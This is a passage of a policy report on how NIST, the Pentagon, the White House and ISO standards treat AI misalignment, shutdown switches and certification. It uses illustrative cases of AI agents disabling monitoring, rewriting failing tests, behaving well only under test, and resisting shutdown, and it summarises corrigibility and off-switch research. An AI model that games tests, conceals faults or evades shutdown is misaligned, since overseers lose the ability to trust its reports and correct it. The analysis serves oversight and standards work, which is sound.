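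Every action in the profile is labeled with the risks it addresses, so a company can look up a risk and find what to do about it, but misalignment is not one of the labels. The action closest to the technical concern is to use interpretability methods, which examine how a model arrives at its outputs, to "verify alignment with intended purpose". NIST lists this action under information integrity and harmful bias. Another action is to document a model's "optimization objectives", meaning what the developer trained it to do. A company that did both would have a record of the intended objective and some evidence about the learned one, although NIST does not specify what result would count as verification.

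MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), a short summary of the submission, highlights three of the proposed actions: checking whether people understand what an AI system is doing, evaluating systems' ability to act as agents, and preventing theft of the systems. Only theft prevention has a clear counterpart in the final profile, an action on assessing security threats. It is also the most conventional of the three and the least related to misalignment.

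### NIST's reasons

NIST gave no explanation for dropping misalignment in particular. It did give general reasons for the profile's scope, and they are respectable ones.

The most important is the rule that the profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base". NIST says it did not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. A company has a limited number of people to work on risk, and a list of everything that might go wrong with future AI would take their attention from privacy breaches and fabricated citations, which were already causing trouble in 2024. The rule also suits an agency whose business is measurement, and MIRI had itself used the word "speculative".

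If NIST had applied the rule consistently, though, it would have included some kinds of misalignment. By 2024, researchers had run a number of experiments on specification gaming, going back at least to OpenAI's 2016 boat race, and on goal misgeneralisation. MIRI had also cited research on sycophancy in leading language models. There was much less evidence that a system would deceive its developers or resist correction, and NIST could reasonably have left both for later.

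NIST was also more generous to the risk from CBRN weapons, which it put first on its list with advice to keep monitoring. Its discussion of them begins "In the future". NIST reports that, in recent studies, language models had given minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, and that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond existing tools. One can defend this placement because researchers had at least run the studies and the potential harm is enormous. The same reasons would have supported a narrow entry on misalignment, covering specification gaming and sycophancy, with similar advice to monitor the rest.

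NIST's next reason was the remit of the public working group that informed the profile. The group dealt with governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). NIST says the suggested actions mainly address these four subjects, which is why so many concern watermarks and the origin of data. The remit explains missing actions better than it explains a missing risk. It also included pre-deployment testing, and a model that behaves well only under test is a problem for such testing. NIST does discuss the gap between laboratory results and real use, but attributes it to factors such as sensitivity to prompt wording and the variety of settings in which people use the systems.

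Finally, NIST observes that many risks of generative AI "originate from human behavior", such as abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing. That is true of much of the list, and rules on acceptable use are a sensible response. But NIST acknowledges in the same passage that risks can also come from a model's design or training. Rules on acceptable use would not have helped the developer in the example of the twenty tests, because no user was misbehaving.

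NIST may have had a further reason that it did not give. The profile lists treating AI systems as human as a risk, and a footnote records that some commenters objected even to "hallucination" because it attributes human characteristics to a machine. Drafters with that worry would probably hesitate to write about a model's goals or deceptions. If this guess is right, the problem was wording, and MIRI had already offered a solution when it described systems that "act as if they have goals".

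### An unknown likelihood in a risk matrix

MIRI's most useful comment was on an action in the draft about risks that an organisation cannot measure. MIRI wrote that the organisation should then assess whether it is safe to continue, and should not implicitly assume that the risk is small. NIST had already accepted the principle in 2023, when it wrote that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the system poses "either a high or low risk". The final profile has an action for documenting such risks and explaining why they cannot be measured, but no accompanying step for deciding whether to continue.

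The omission matters because, under Manage 1.2, an organisation prioritises documented risks by impact, likelihood, and the resources or methods available to treat them. If a risk's likelihood is unknown, the organisation has to assign one before it can rank the risk.

NIST does not prescribe a scoring method. A common one is the 5×5 matrix, in which a company rates a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. For example, a company that uses a coding agent might have two entries in its risk register. The first is that faulty code from the agent sometimes takes a service offline. Based on its logs, the company rates the likelihood 4 and the severity 3, for a score of 12. The second is that the agent might disable the software that monitors it and corrupt customers' records. The severity would be 5, but this has never happened at the company and nobody knows how likely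 it is. The analyst has to enter a number for likelihood and chooses 1, so this risk scores 5 and ranks below the outages.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code takes a service offline | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Agent disables monitoring and corrupts records, unknown entered as 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The same risk, with the unknown left as a range | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 to 25 |

The more severe risk now ranks below a routine one. A likelihood of 1 means "rare" on this scale, but the analyst had no information about how likely the risk was. A likelihood of 3 would have given a score of 15 and reversed the order, so the ranking depends on a number that nobody measured.

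Entering 3 as a matter of policy would replace one error with another, because every disaster that anyone could imagine would then score 15 and outrank the outage that the company actually suffers. Under NIST's principle that an unmeasured risk is neither high nor low, the accurate entry is the range, from 5 to 25. A manager who sees that range can tell that the risk's place in the queue is unknown and that the next step is to narrow it down, for example by running the agent on a copy of the system where it could disable the monitoring.

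Concealment makes this harder. Suppose the company starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent has such a tendency, and that an agent without the tendency always passes the test. If the test catches a bad agent nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If a bad agent usually behaves well when tested, so that the test catches it only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 9%. Both results look identical in the register, so a company that doesn't know how well its test works against concealment can't tell how much a clean result should lower its suspicion.

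The matrix also compresses severity, a flaw that affects every rare and severe risk. If an outage costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of happening in a given year, and corrupted records would cost $10 million with a 1% chance, the expected losses are $10,000 and $100,000. The risk that scored 5 is therefore ten times as costly as the one that scored 12. NIST is now moving towards comparing risks in this way. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, announced draft guidance on expressing technology risks, including those of "super intelligence", in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other business risks. Financial estimates help because they have no upper limit, whereas the matrix's severity score stops at 5. But the calculation depends on a probability even more than the matrix did, and an analyst with no evidence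 can still make a severe risk look negligible by entering a very small probability.

The 2023 rule about stopping when catastrophic risks are present does not mention likelihood, so it can apply even to a risk that ranks low in the queue. Under a related action in the profile, a company should devise a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. In both cases the company decides whether the condition is met, and a company that has scored the risk as 5 out of 25 is unlikely to decide that it is.

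### The revision since July 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework. According to NIST, the revision includes removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Of these subjects, the 2023 text names only diversity, equity and inclusion, in a category on the workforce. The 2024 profile mentions misinformation and carbon emissions, so NIST would have more to remove there if it applied the instruction to both documents. The instruction does not mention misalignment.

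NIST had not published a revised framework by 5 December 2026. The project's main web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers the generative AI profile and version 1.0 of the framework, with a notice that a revision is under way. An earlier copy of the page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), gave President Biden's executive order as part of the reason for the generative AI profile and listed a State Department profile on AI and human rights, but the current page mentions neither.

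In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents. It is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy treats an agent as something an attacker can subvert, much as the 2024 profile did when it reworded MIRI's item on circumvention.

NIST wrote in 2024 that future updates to the profile might add risks as evidence emerged. Much evidence has emerged since, including the British experiments on reward hacking and the case of GPT-5.2 deleting a test script it could not satisfy. Specification gaming and some forms of concealment would now easily meet NIST's evidence rule. Adding either would require a revision of the profile, and the only published instructions for that revision concern what to remove.

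## The requirement that an AI system can be switched off

Manage 2.4, the NIST item on deactivating AI systems that depart from their intended use, probably descends from an ethics principle that a Pentagon advisory board approved in October 2019. At least one member of that board worried that AI systems would get around their designers' rules and try to preserve themselves. The later versions of the clause don't mention that possibility.

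### The board's "off switch question"

In July 2018 the Defense Department asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethics principles for military AI. The board was drawn mostly from technology companies and universities and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that the board started with 25 draft principles. After 15 months it had five: the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

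The "Governable" principle covered switching AI systems off. Its first wording called for AI systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) took this to suggest that military AI should diagnose its own faults and deactivate whatever was causing them, which no AI could do then.

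The Defense Innovation Board met on 31 October 2019 to vote on the principles. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that deliberations "swirled around" the "off switch question". Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Applied Invention, said that AI systems he had built discovered "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and that their behaviour was sometimes "self-preserving" and out of step with the designer's goals. He considered this one of the most dangerous potential aspects of AI. His description covers both source and resistance, as this report uses those terms.

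The board changed the wording to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and passed the principles unanimously. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the board, told reporters that the earlier wording had already allowed a person to turn a system off, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* reports that some members had argued that the earlier text left too much to chance.

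Medin also said an automated switch could be a conventional program with fixed rules that supervises the less predictable AI, or a piece of hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compares the hardware version to the gear on old fighter planes that stopped the machine gun from firing whenever a propeller blade was in the way.

In a footnote to *AI Principles*, a long supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board considered a stricter option, which was for the department to design AI systems that people could disable completely. The board didn't adopt it because the military already has non-AI weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. But it added that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" were "not unreasonable", and gave this as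 a reason for the wording it chose.

The same document cites technical research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) on what they called safe interruptibility. A system that keeps learning while people interrupt it may treat the interruptions as a fact about the world and learn to avoid them. For example, if operators stop a warehouse robot whenever it goes outside in the rain, the robot may learn that outdoor work brings less reward and stay indoors on dry days too. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods don't have this flaw and that others can be modified to remove it. The board recommended designing for safe interruption "where appropriate", and warned that it was "no easy task" with systems that learn continually.

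### From "unintended behavior" to "intended use"

The Defense Department adopted the principles in February 2020. Its *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) attributes them to the board's recommendations, so their lineage is documented up to this point. The department shortened the clause to "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It removed "escalatory", which had given engineers one kind of behaviour to look for, and "human or automated", the phrase that had settled the board's argument.

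Dropping the word "human" may not have changed much in practice. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the principle meant "there has to be a way" to turn such a system off. The adopted version also improves on the board's by making the department responsible. The board had written that AI systems "should be designed and engineered" to be governable, without saying by whom, while the new text begins "The department will design and engineer".

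The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (December 2020) set out principles for AI in civilian agencies. Under section 3(g), agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with their intended use or this order". The clause probably derives from the Pentagon's principles, which the order names as a precedent and which also use the words "disengage", "deactivate" and "demonstrate". This isn't certain, because the order doesn't attribute the clause to the Pentagon and also cites the intelligence agencies' principles.

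Manage 2.4 in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* uses nearly the same words as the order. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems "that demonstrate performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use". NIST added that organisations should apply the mechanisms as well as have them, and should ensure that "responsibilities are assigned and understood". The wording is too close for coincidence, but again there is no attribution. The references for this item in NIST's online playbook, *Manage*, are two guides to decommissioning software.

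| Text | What triggers the switch | Who uses it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "human or automated" | advice to the Secretary of Defense |
| Defense Department, February 2020 | "unintended behavior" | not stated | department policy |
| White House, December 2020 | performance or outcomes "inconsistent with their intended use or this order" | not stated | "should", for civilian agencies |
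| NIST, January 2023 | performance or outcomes "inconsistent with intended use" | whoever has the assigned responsibility | voluntary |

The December 2020 change in what triggers a shutdown matters most. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug honestly but also turns off the program that logs its actions, because logging slows it down. Nobody intended that, so under the Pentagon's wording the company should be able to switch the agent off. Under NIST's wording, a manager could reply that the agent was meant to fix bugs and did, so its performance and outcomes were fine. Someone could argue the opposite, because "performance" is vague. But the newer wording puts more emphasis on results, and a misaligned system can produce good results for a long time.

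The newer wording is better in other cases. If nurses begin asking a hospital's scheduling assistant about drug doses, and it answers as its developer built it to, its behaviour is arguably not unintended. But Manage 2.4 still applies, because the hospital bought the assistant for scheduling. An auditor can also compare results with a written statement of intended use, whereas nobody keeps a list of everything a developer did not intend, and such a list would include many harmless surprises. The change is a sensible correction for an agency that buys ordinary software, but it is mostly a loss for dealing with misalignment, since the company may have to wait for a bad outcome before the clause clearly applies.

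The order gave the clause more force than the word "should" suggests. Agencies had to make an inventory of their AI applications, check each one against the order, and within 120 days draw up plans to fix or retire those that failed. Once the plans were approved, agencies had another 180 days to try to carry them out, "subject to existing resource levels". But the order doesn't apply to defence systems, AI research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

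### What organisations do under Manage 2.4

In the playbook, NIST says an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system, for example when the system reaches the end of its life, poses a risk above the organisation's tolerance, has a problem the organisation can't afford to fix, or creates an imminent danger that can't be remedied in time. NIST suggests keeping a backup system, setting thresholds for deactivation, preserving evidence, looking for the root cause, and deciding what would justify bringing the system back. It also concedes that performance outside the intended use does not always increase risk.

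The playbook's advice is good, and it would apply equally well to ordinary faulty software, such as a payroll program. A NIST slide presentation on the framework calls decommissioning mechanisms "kill switches", though the playbook contains nothing that dramatic. All the suggested actions concern the organisation and its procedures, so an organisation could follow every one without asking how the AI system would behave when someone tried to stop it.

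The 2024 generative AI profile lists four actions under the item. An organisation should plan how to tell people about a "deactivation or disengagement", report incidents that meet the criteria for one to its risk managers, fix the underlying problems on a stated timetable, and review the criteria regularly. NIST put the action it had adapted from MIRI, ensuring that a system can be deactivated, under a different item about retiring systems.

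The clause also appears in private compliance catalogues. The Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026) is one of 1,534 controls in a catalogue for companies, and it repeats NIST's phrase about performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use. The control requires a mechanism "to define the criteria and responsible party(ies)" for switching a system off. A company could arguably satisfy it with a two-page policy that names a manager and some thresholds, even if nobody had ever tested the switch. An auditor can easily check such a policy, which is probably part of its appeal. ISO has its own specification on controllability, and the Pentagon has separate rules for autonomous weapons.

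### Corrigibility

Researchers started from a different problem, which was how to make a system leave the switch alone. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, gave the idea its technical form. Stuart Armstrong, one of its four authors, later co-wrote the research on interruption that the Pentagon's board cited. The paper defines a corrigible system as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also keeps safety measures such as the shutdown button working, or at least reports that they have broken, and makes sure that any new system it builds has the same properties.

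It is hard to make a system accept being switched off by adjusting its rewards. Suppose a system scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down when somebody presses a button. It gains 10 by blocking the button. If the designer raises the score for shutdown to 15, the system gains 5 by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. If the score for shutdown is exactly 10, the system gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But it also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so if repairing the button lowers its score by even 0.1 points, it scores higher by leaving the button broken.

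Soares and colleagues studied more careful versions of this indifference method, which automatically correct the score so that shutdown is always worth as much as carrying on. None met all their requirements, and they left the problem open. In their terms, Manage 2.4 covers a shutdown button and someone to press it, but not the system's incentives.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues found conditions under which a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Only the human knows *U*. The human is also rational, so they allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the machine off if *U* is negative.

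The machine's aim is to get as much value for the human as it can. Acting is worth the average of *U*, written E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. Deferring yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is not, which is the larger of the two, max(*U*, 0). Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must then hold for the averages, which gives the result:

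E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

So deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether *U* is positive or negative, because the human's decision gives the machine information it lacks.

For example, suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to *U* being +10 and 0.4 to *U* being −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the machine defers, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. By its own estimate, the machine would lose 6 points of value by disabling its off switch.

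The incentive reverses when the machine is certain and the human makes mistakes. If the machine is sure that *U* is +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the machine gains 1 point by bypassing the switch.

| The machine's belief about *U* | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
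| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | 1 in 10 | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| +10 for certain | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| +10 for certain | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

As the second row shows, an imperfect human is well worth consulting when the machine has doubts. With the same two possible values and the same error rate in both directions, acting is better than deferring only when the machine is more than about 95% confident that the action is good. This is reassuring if the machine is cautious, but a more capable machine tends to be more confident, often with good reason, and harder for people to judge correctly. Both changes reduce the value of deferring, so growing capability can undermine the argument even if nothing else goes wrong.

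A more basic limit is that the game assumes the machine is trying to maximise *U*, the value to the human, and merely doesn't know what it is. A misaligned machine is trying to maximise something else. Suppose a coding agent has learned to produce clean test reports, and a clean report is worth 10 to it whatever the developer thinks. If a developer who inspected its work would stop it half the time, deferring would be worth 5 to the agent and acting would be worth 10. The agent has no reason to defer, because the developer's judgement has no bearing on its goal. Uncertainty about human wishes gives a system a reason to accept an off switch only if it already aims to satisfy those wishes, and a system that may be misaligned may not have that aim.

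### When a switch goes unused or fails

The clause works if somebody notices the problem, that person wants to stop the system, and the system does not resist. Each of these conditions can fail independently.

The word "demonstrate" has been in every version of the requirement since 2019. People can switch off a system that demonstrates unintended behaviour or poor outcomes, but a system that conceals a fault does not demonstrate it. The developer in the example of the twenty tests saw a perfect score and would have had no reason to switch the system off. The board had at least asked for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm", and the Pentagon kept a similar phrase. Section 3(g) of the order calls for regular testing instead. NIST's framework lists monitoring as a separate item, so an organisation can choose Manage 2.4 without it.

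Someone who does notice a problem may still prefer to keep the system running. MIRI told NIST in 2024 that there may be "strong economic or social incentives" against deactivation, even when safety requires it. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around a model loses money as soon as it switches the model off. The harm this prevents may never become visible, so a manager who acted in time has to explain an expensive outage without evidence that it prevented anything. Two of the playbook's suggestions reduce these incentives. A backup system makes a shutdown less expensive, and a threshold agreed in advance makes it harder for a manager to justify waiting.

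Hillis raised the possibility that a system might oppose being switched off, but the later texts leave it out. Experimenters have since found that some language models sometimes interfere with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Drafters could defend the later texts' omission by arguing that a switch should never depend on the system's cooperation. Medin's hardware cut-out fits that view, because it works whatever the system has learned to pursue. It is the better design wherever engineers can say in advance what the system must never do and can prevent the system from interfering with the switch.

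A gun is easier to switch off than a software agent. Medin said the cyber domain would be much more complicated, because nobody can limit a system's scope there as they can in the physical world. An agent with an administrator's password may be able to edit the program that is supposed to stop it. For such agents, a committee could add a requirement about behaviour: "The provider shall show that the agent does not alter, delay or evade shutdown when shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task." The provider would be responsible for meeting this requirement, with the trial logs as evidence, and the pass condition could be zero cases of interference. A model that detected the trials might pass them and still resist shutdown later, so the provider would also need the external switch.

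## ISO standards and certification

Neither the Pentagon's principles nor NIST's framework leads to a certificate that a company can show its customers. An ISO standard can. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has written four documents that bear on misalignment, and companies can get certified against the first of them:

- ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is a management system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and it applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products.
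- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. 42001 refers readers to it for help with deciding how much risk to accept.
- ISO/IEC TS 8200, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), describes what a system needs if a person or another machine is to take control of it.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with AI in functional safety, the engineering of protective functions such as one that stops a machine before it injures somebody. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements.

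ISO sells these standards and offers only previews for free. The preview of 42001 covers the clauses on risk and ends partway through the clause on impact assessment. A customer who wants to know what a supplier's certificate required therefore has to pay for the rest, including the list of controls in Annex A. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), records that European standards bodies adopted the same text in 2026. This adoption is separate from the harmonised standards planned under the EU's AI Act.

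### The coding agent's developer applies for a certificate

Suppose a company sells the coding agent from the twenty-test example, which has learned to rewrite any test it can't pass. The company wants a 42001 certificate.

The organisation starts by declaring its context, which includes considering the "intended purpose" of its AI systems, determining its own role and setting the scope of its management system. It writes that the agent repairs bugs in customers' software. Somebody drafting that sentence might notice the fault, because the reward measured only whether the tests passed, and code can pass its tests without the bug being repaired. But the drafter has no standard term for an objective that the agent picked up in training. In ISO/IEC 42001, an "AI objective" is a result that the organisation sets for itself, and the standard takes its other terms from ISO/IEC 22989, which refers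 to "human-defined objectives".

The company also chooses which parts of itself are within the scope. If only part of a larger body is included, "organisation" means that part alone. The company might certify the division that sells the agent and leave out the team that trains it, though an outside auditor could well object.

Risk assessment is the best opportunity to raise misalignment as a risk. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then builds a process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results". It estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and "where applicable, the realistic likelihood". An engineer who has read about specification gaming can write "agent alters tests" in the risk register, and the company then has to deal with it. If nobody records the risk, the results can still be consistent, because two assessors who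 both overlook it will agree. Only an auditor who already knows about the problem could argue that the results are not "valid".

Next the company chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, and compares them with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary. Annex A includes a control on verifying and validating AI systems, for which the company defines its own measures and criteria. If the company requires the agent to pass 95% of the tests, an agent that repairs the bug honestly but passes only 18 of 20 (90%) fails. An agent that rewrites the tests passes all 20 and meets the criterion, so the fault improves the company's evidence.

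The statement of applicability lists the controls, with a reason for including or excluding each one. A company may exclude a control because the risk assessment didn't show a need for it. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk, so a company can identify the fault, decide not to fix it and still conform.

The company then audits itself or pays someone else to do it, and afterwards an outside certification body conducts a separate audit (ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates). The auditors compare the evidence with the standard and the company's own procedures. They ask for the risk register, the statement of applicability, the validation record and the management approval, and the company can produce all of them. An auditor who opened the version-control log would see that the agent had changed the test files. Auditors are free to look there,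 but a company that never identified the risk has no procedure that would lead anyone to the log.

The table compares this company with a competitor that has an identical agent and a better-informed engineer.

| Step | Company that overlooks the fault | Company that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared context | the agent repairs bugs | the same |
| Risk assessment | no entry | "agent alters tests", likelihood unknown |
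| Choice of controls | agent must pass 95% of the tests | locked test files, and a second set of tests that the agent never sees |
| Statement of applicability | nothing on tampering | both controls, with reasons |
| Internal audit | validation record is complete | validation record is complete, and the log shows no changed test files |
| Outside audit | conforms | conforms |
| Certificate | issued | issued |

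A customer who compares the two certificates will find no difference. The first company's certificate isn't fraudulent, because the company does have the working management system that the certificate attests to.

This changes once a customer complains. An organisation that finds it has failed to meet a requirement must act on the cause and prevent a recurrence. A company that heard about the rewritten tests and did nothing could lose its certificate. The rule is useful, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault in use.

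### Who holds the certificate

Amazon Web Services announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 covering Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, a service through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft later announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. These certificates cover services and company processes and do not establish what a model has learned to pursue.

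Anthropic's case shows that the two kinds of claim have little to do with each other. Later in 2025, the company published research on models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved more widely. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because a company that studies such a fault and publishes the results is arguably managing it rather well. But a buyer who took the certificate as evidence against the fault would have been mistaken.

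### Audits of controls

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described the general pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread through British public life, including to hospitals and universities. The new auditors could rarely judge a treatment or a lecture themselves, so they examined the organisation's own arrangements for judging it. Power called this the "control of control". Organisations responded by making themselves auditable, writing procedures and keeping records that auditors could check.

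Power saw two ways auditing can go wrong. The paperwork can become detached from the work, so that a compliance office satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit can take over the work, so that people do whatever leaves a good record. The second danger oddly resembles specification gaming. In the example, the company and its agent have the same weakness because both are rewarded for passing a test.

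Process requirements are useful despite this criticism. Checking controls is often the only affordable way to audit an organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day. ISO/IEC 42001 also obliges top management to assign responsibilities, and the company to keep records and have a designated manager accept the remaining risk, all of which a later, better test will need. Its list of controls is open, so a company can add a new test without waiting for a revision of the standard. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) goes further and calls governance the primary failure mode in real incidents. It says that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before release. It bases this on audits of more than fifty AI systems, but doesn't publish a count of the failures.

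Evidence from older fields is mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard that much of 42001's structure is modelled on. Adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs didn't. The companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so better management may explain some of the difference. If the results carry over to AI, a certificate is a fair sign that a company is well run, but only weak evidence about anything the company wasn't trying to improve.

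*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution auditing at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

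Companies also choose and pay the bodies that certify them to 42001, so the Gujarat reforms would probably help there too. But the second reading worked because smoke from a chimney is the same whoever measures it. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, even an honest second auditor will repeat the first one's mistake. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way, because the company had programmed them to run cleanly only when their software detected a test.

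### The gap for agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and they make the same complaint about 42001 that Power makes about audits in general. They write that it operates on an organisation's management processes and not on "what a model does when tested". They illustrate the alternative by grading a privacy risk, using published test results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put an email address into the model's context and tried to make the model reveal it. The model disclosed the address in 0% of trials when asked directly, in 51% after seeing one example of a disclosure, and in 84% after three. The average is 45%, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade on the worst result and give the model an E, the lowest mark.

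A company could implement every privacy control in Annex A and still sell that model. It could detect the problem by adding the test to its controls. A similar test for misalignment would vary something other than user pressure, such as what the model believes its grader rewards.

The same paper compares Eticas's own list of risks with 18 outside frameworks, rating each framework's match as close, weaker or none in eight broad categories. ISO/IEC 42001 has close matches for six, including bias, privacy and security. It has none for environmental impact or for "Agentic AI", which covers systems that plan, use tools and act with little human involvement.

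| Match for "Agentic AI" | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Close | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile, OWASP's agentic top ten, AIR 2024, IBM's AI Risk Atlas |
| Weaker | EU AI Act, NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | the other eleven, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's generative AI profile |

The first three of the close matches were written for agents and date from 2025. The authors conclude that only purpose-built frameworks and IBM's atlas cover agents directly, though their own table adds AIR 2024, a catalogue of risks that researchers compiled from regulations and company policies. Eticas's staff made the matches by hand, and the company sells audits, so it benefits from gaps in the existing rules. The pattern is still plausible, because most of the frameworks without a match were finished before companies began to use agents widely.

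Timing doesn't explain everything, though. Researchers knew about specification gaming long before 2023, and one of the committee's own documents describes it.

### Reward hacking in the safety report

ISO/IEC TR 5469 came out in January 2024, three weeks after 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards has issued an identical text, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which has a short clause on reward hacking. The clause defines the term much as researchers do and adds that a mathematically better solution may be dangerous in the real world. Its example is a camera system rewarded for detecting people. The system learns to follow whoever it has found, because that keeps producing detections, and may miss a critical event elsewhere.

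The clause offers two remedies. One is to have an independent system check the rewards that the first system claims and learn to counter its exploits. This is reasonable, but the checker also has a reward that it could exploit. The other is for developers to train a separate reward function on the desired outcome alone. This assumes that they can specify that outcome, and the original problem often arises because they failed to do so.

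The report also describes the limits of testing. In ordinary safety engineering, testers compare the product with a written specification. In machine learning, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so testers have no individual statements to check. Engineers also like to verify each safeguard separately, but examples added to the training data to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles others.

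For these reasons the report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. Class III is useful because it lets an engineer record that no adequate test exists, whereas a risk matrix would require a number. But the report is not binding, and the certifiable standard's clauses on planning and risk do not mention the fault that the report describes.

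### Hazards instead of values

An argument from safety engineering supports the committee's hazard-based approach. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) says that AI researchers confuse system requirements with safety, two long-established engineering concepts. A system requirement expresses what the people behind a system want it to do, while safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings. Khlaaf classes "value alignment", the aim of making a system's goals match human values, as a system requirement because it is about what people want, and she says it should not count even as a part of safety.

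Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement in a way that causes a crash. In her view, developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended avoid asking who might be hurt when it does.

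Alignment is not enough for safety. An agent that faithfully carries out a harmful instruction is aligned with its user but can endanger other people. TS 8200 similarly notes that a system can be in an unsafe state and still operate as specified.

Her alternative begins with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Analysts then list the hazards in that domain, each with a trigger, possible effects, a severity and a likelihood. They derive safety requirements from the mitigations. An entry for the coding agent, sold to a company that writes hospital software, might read as follows.

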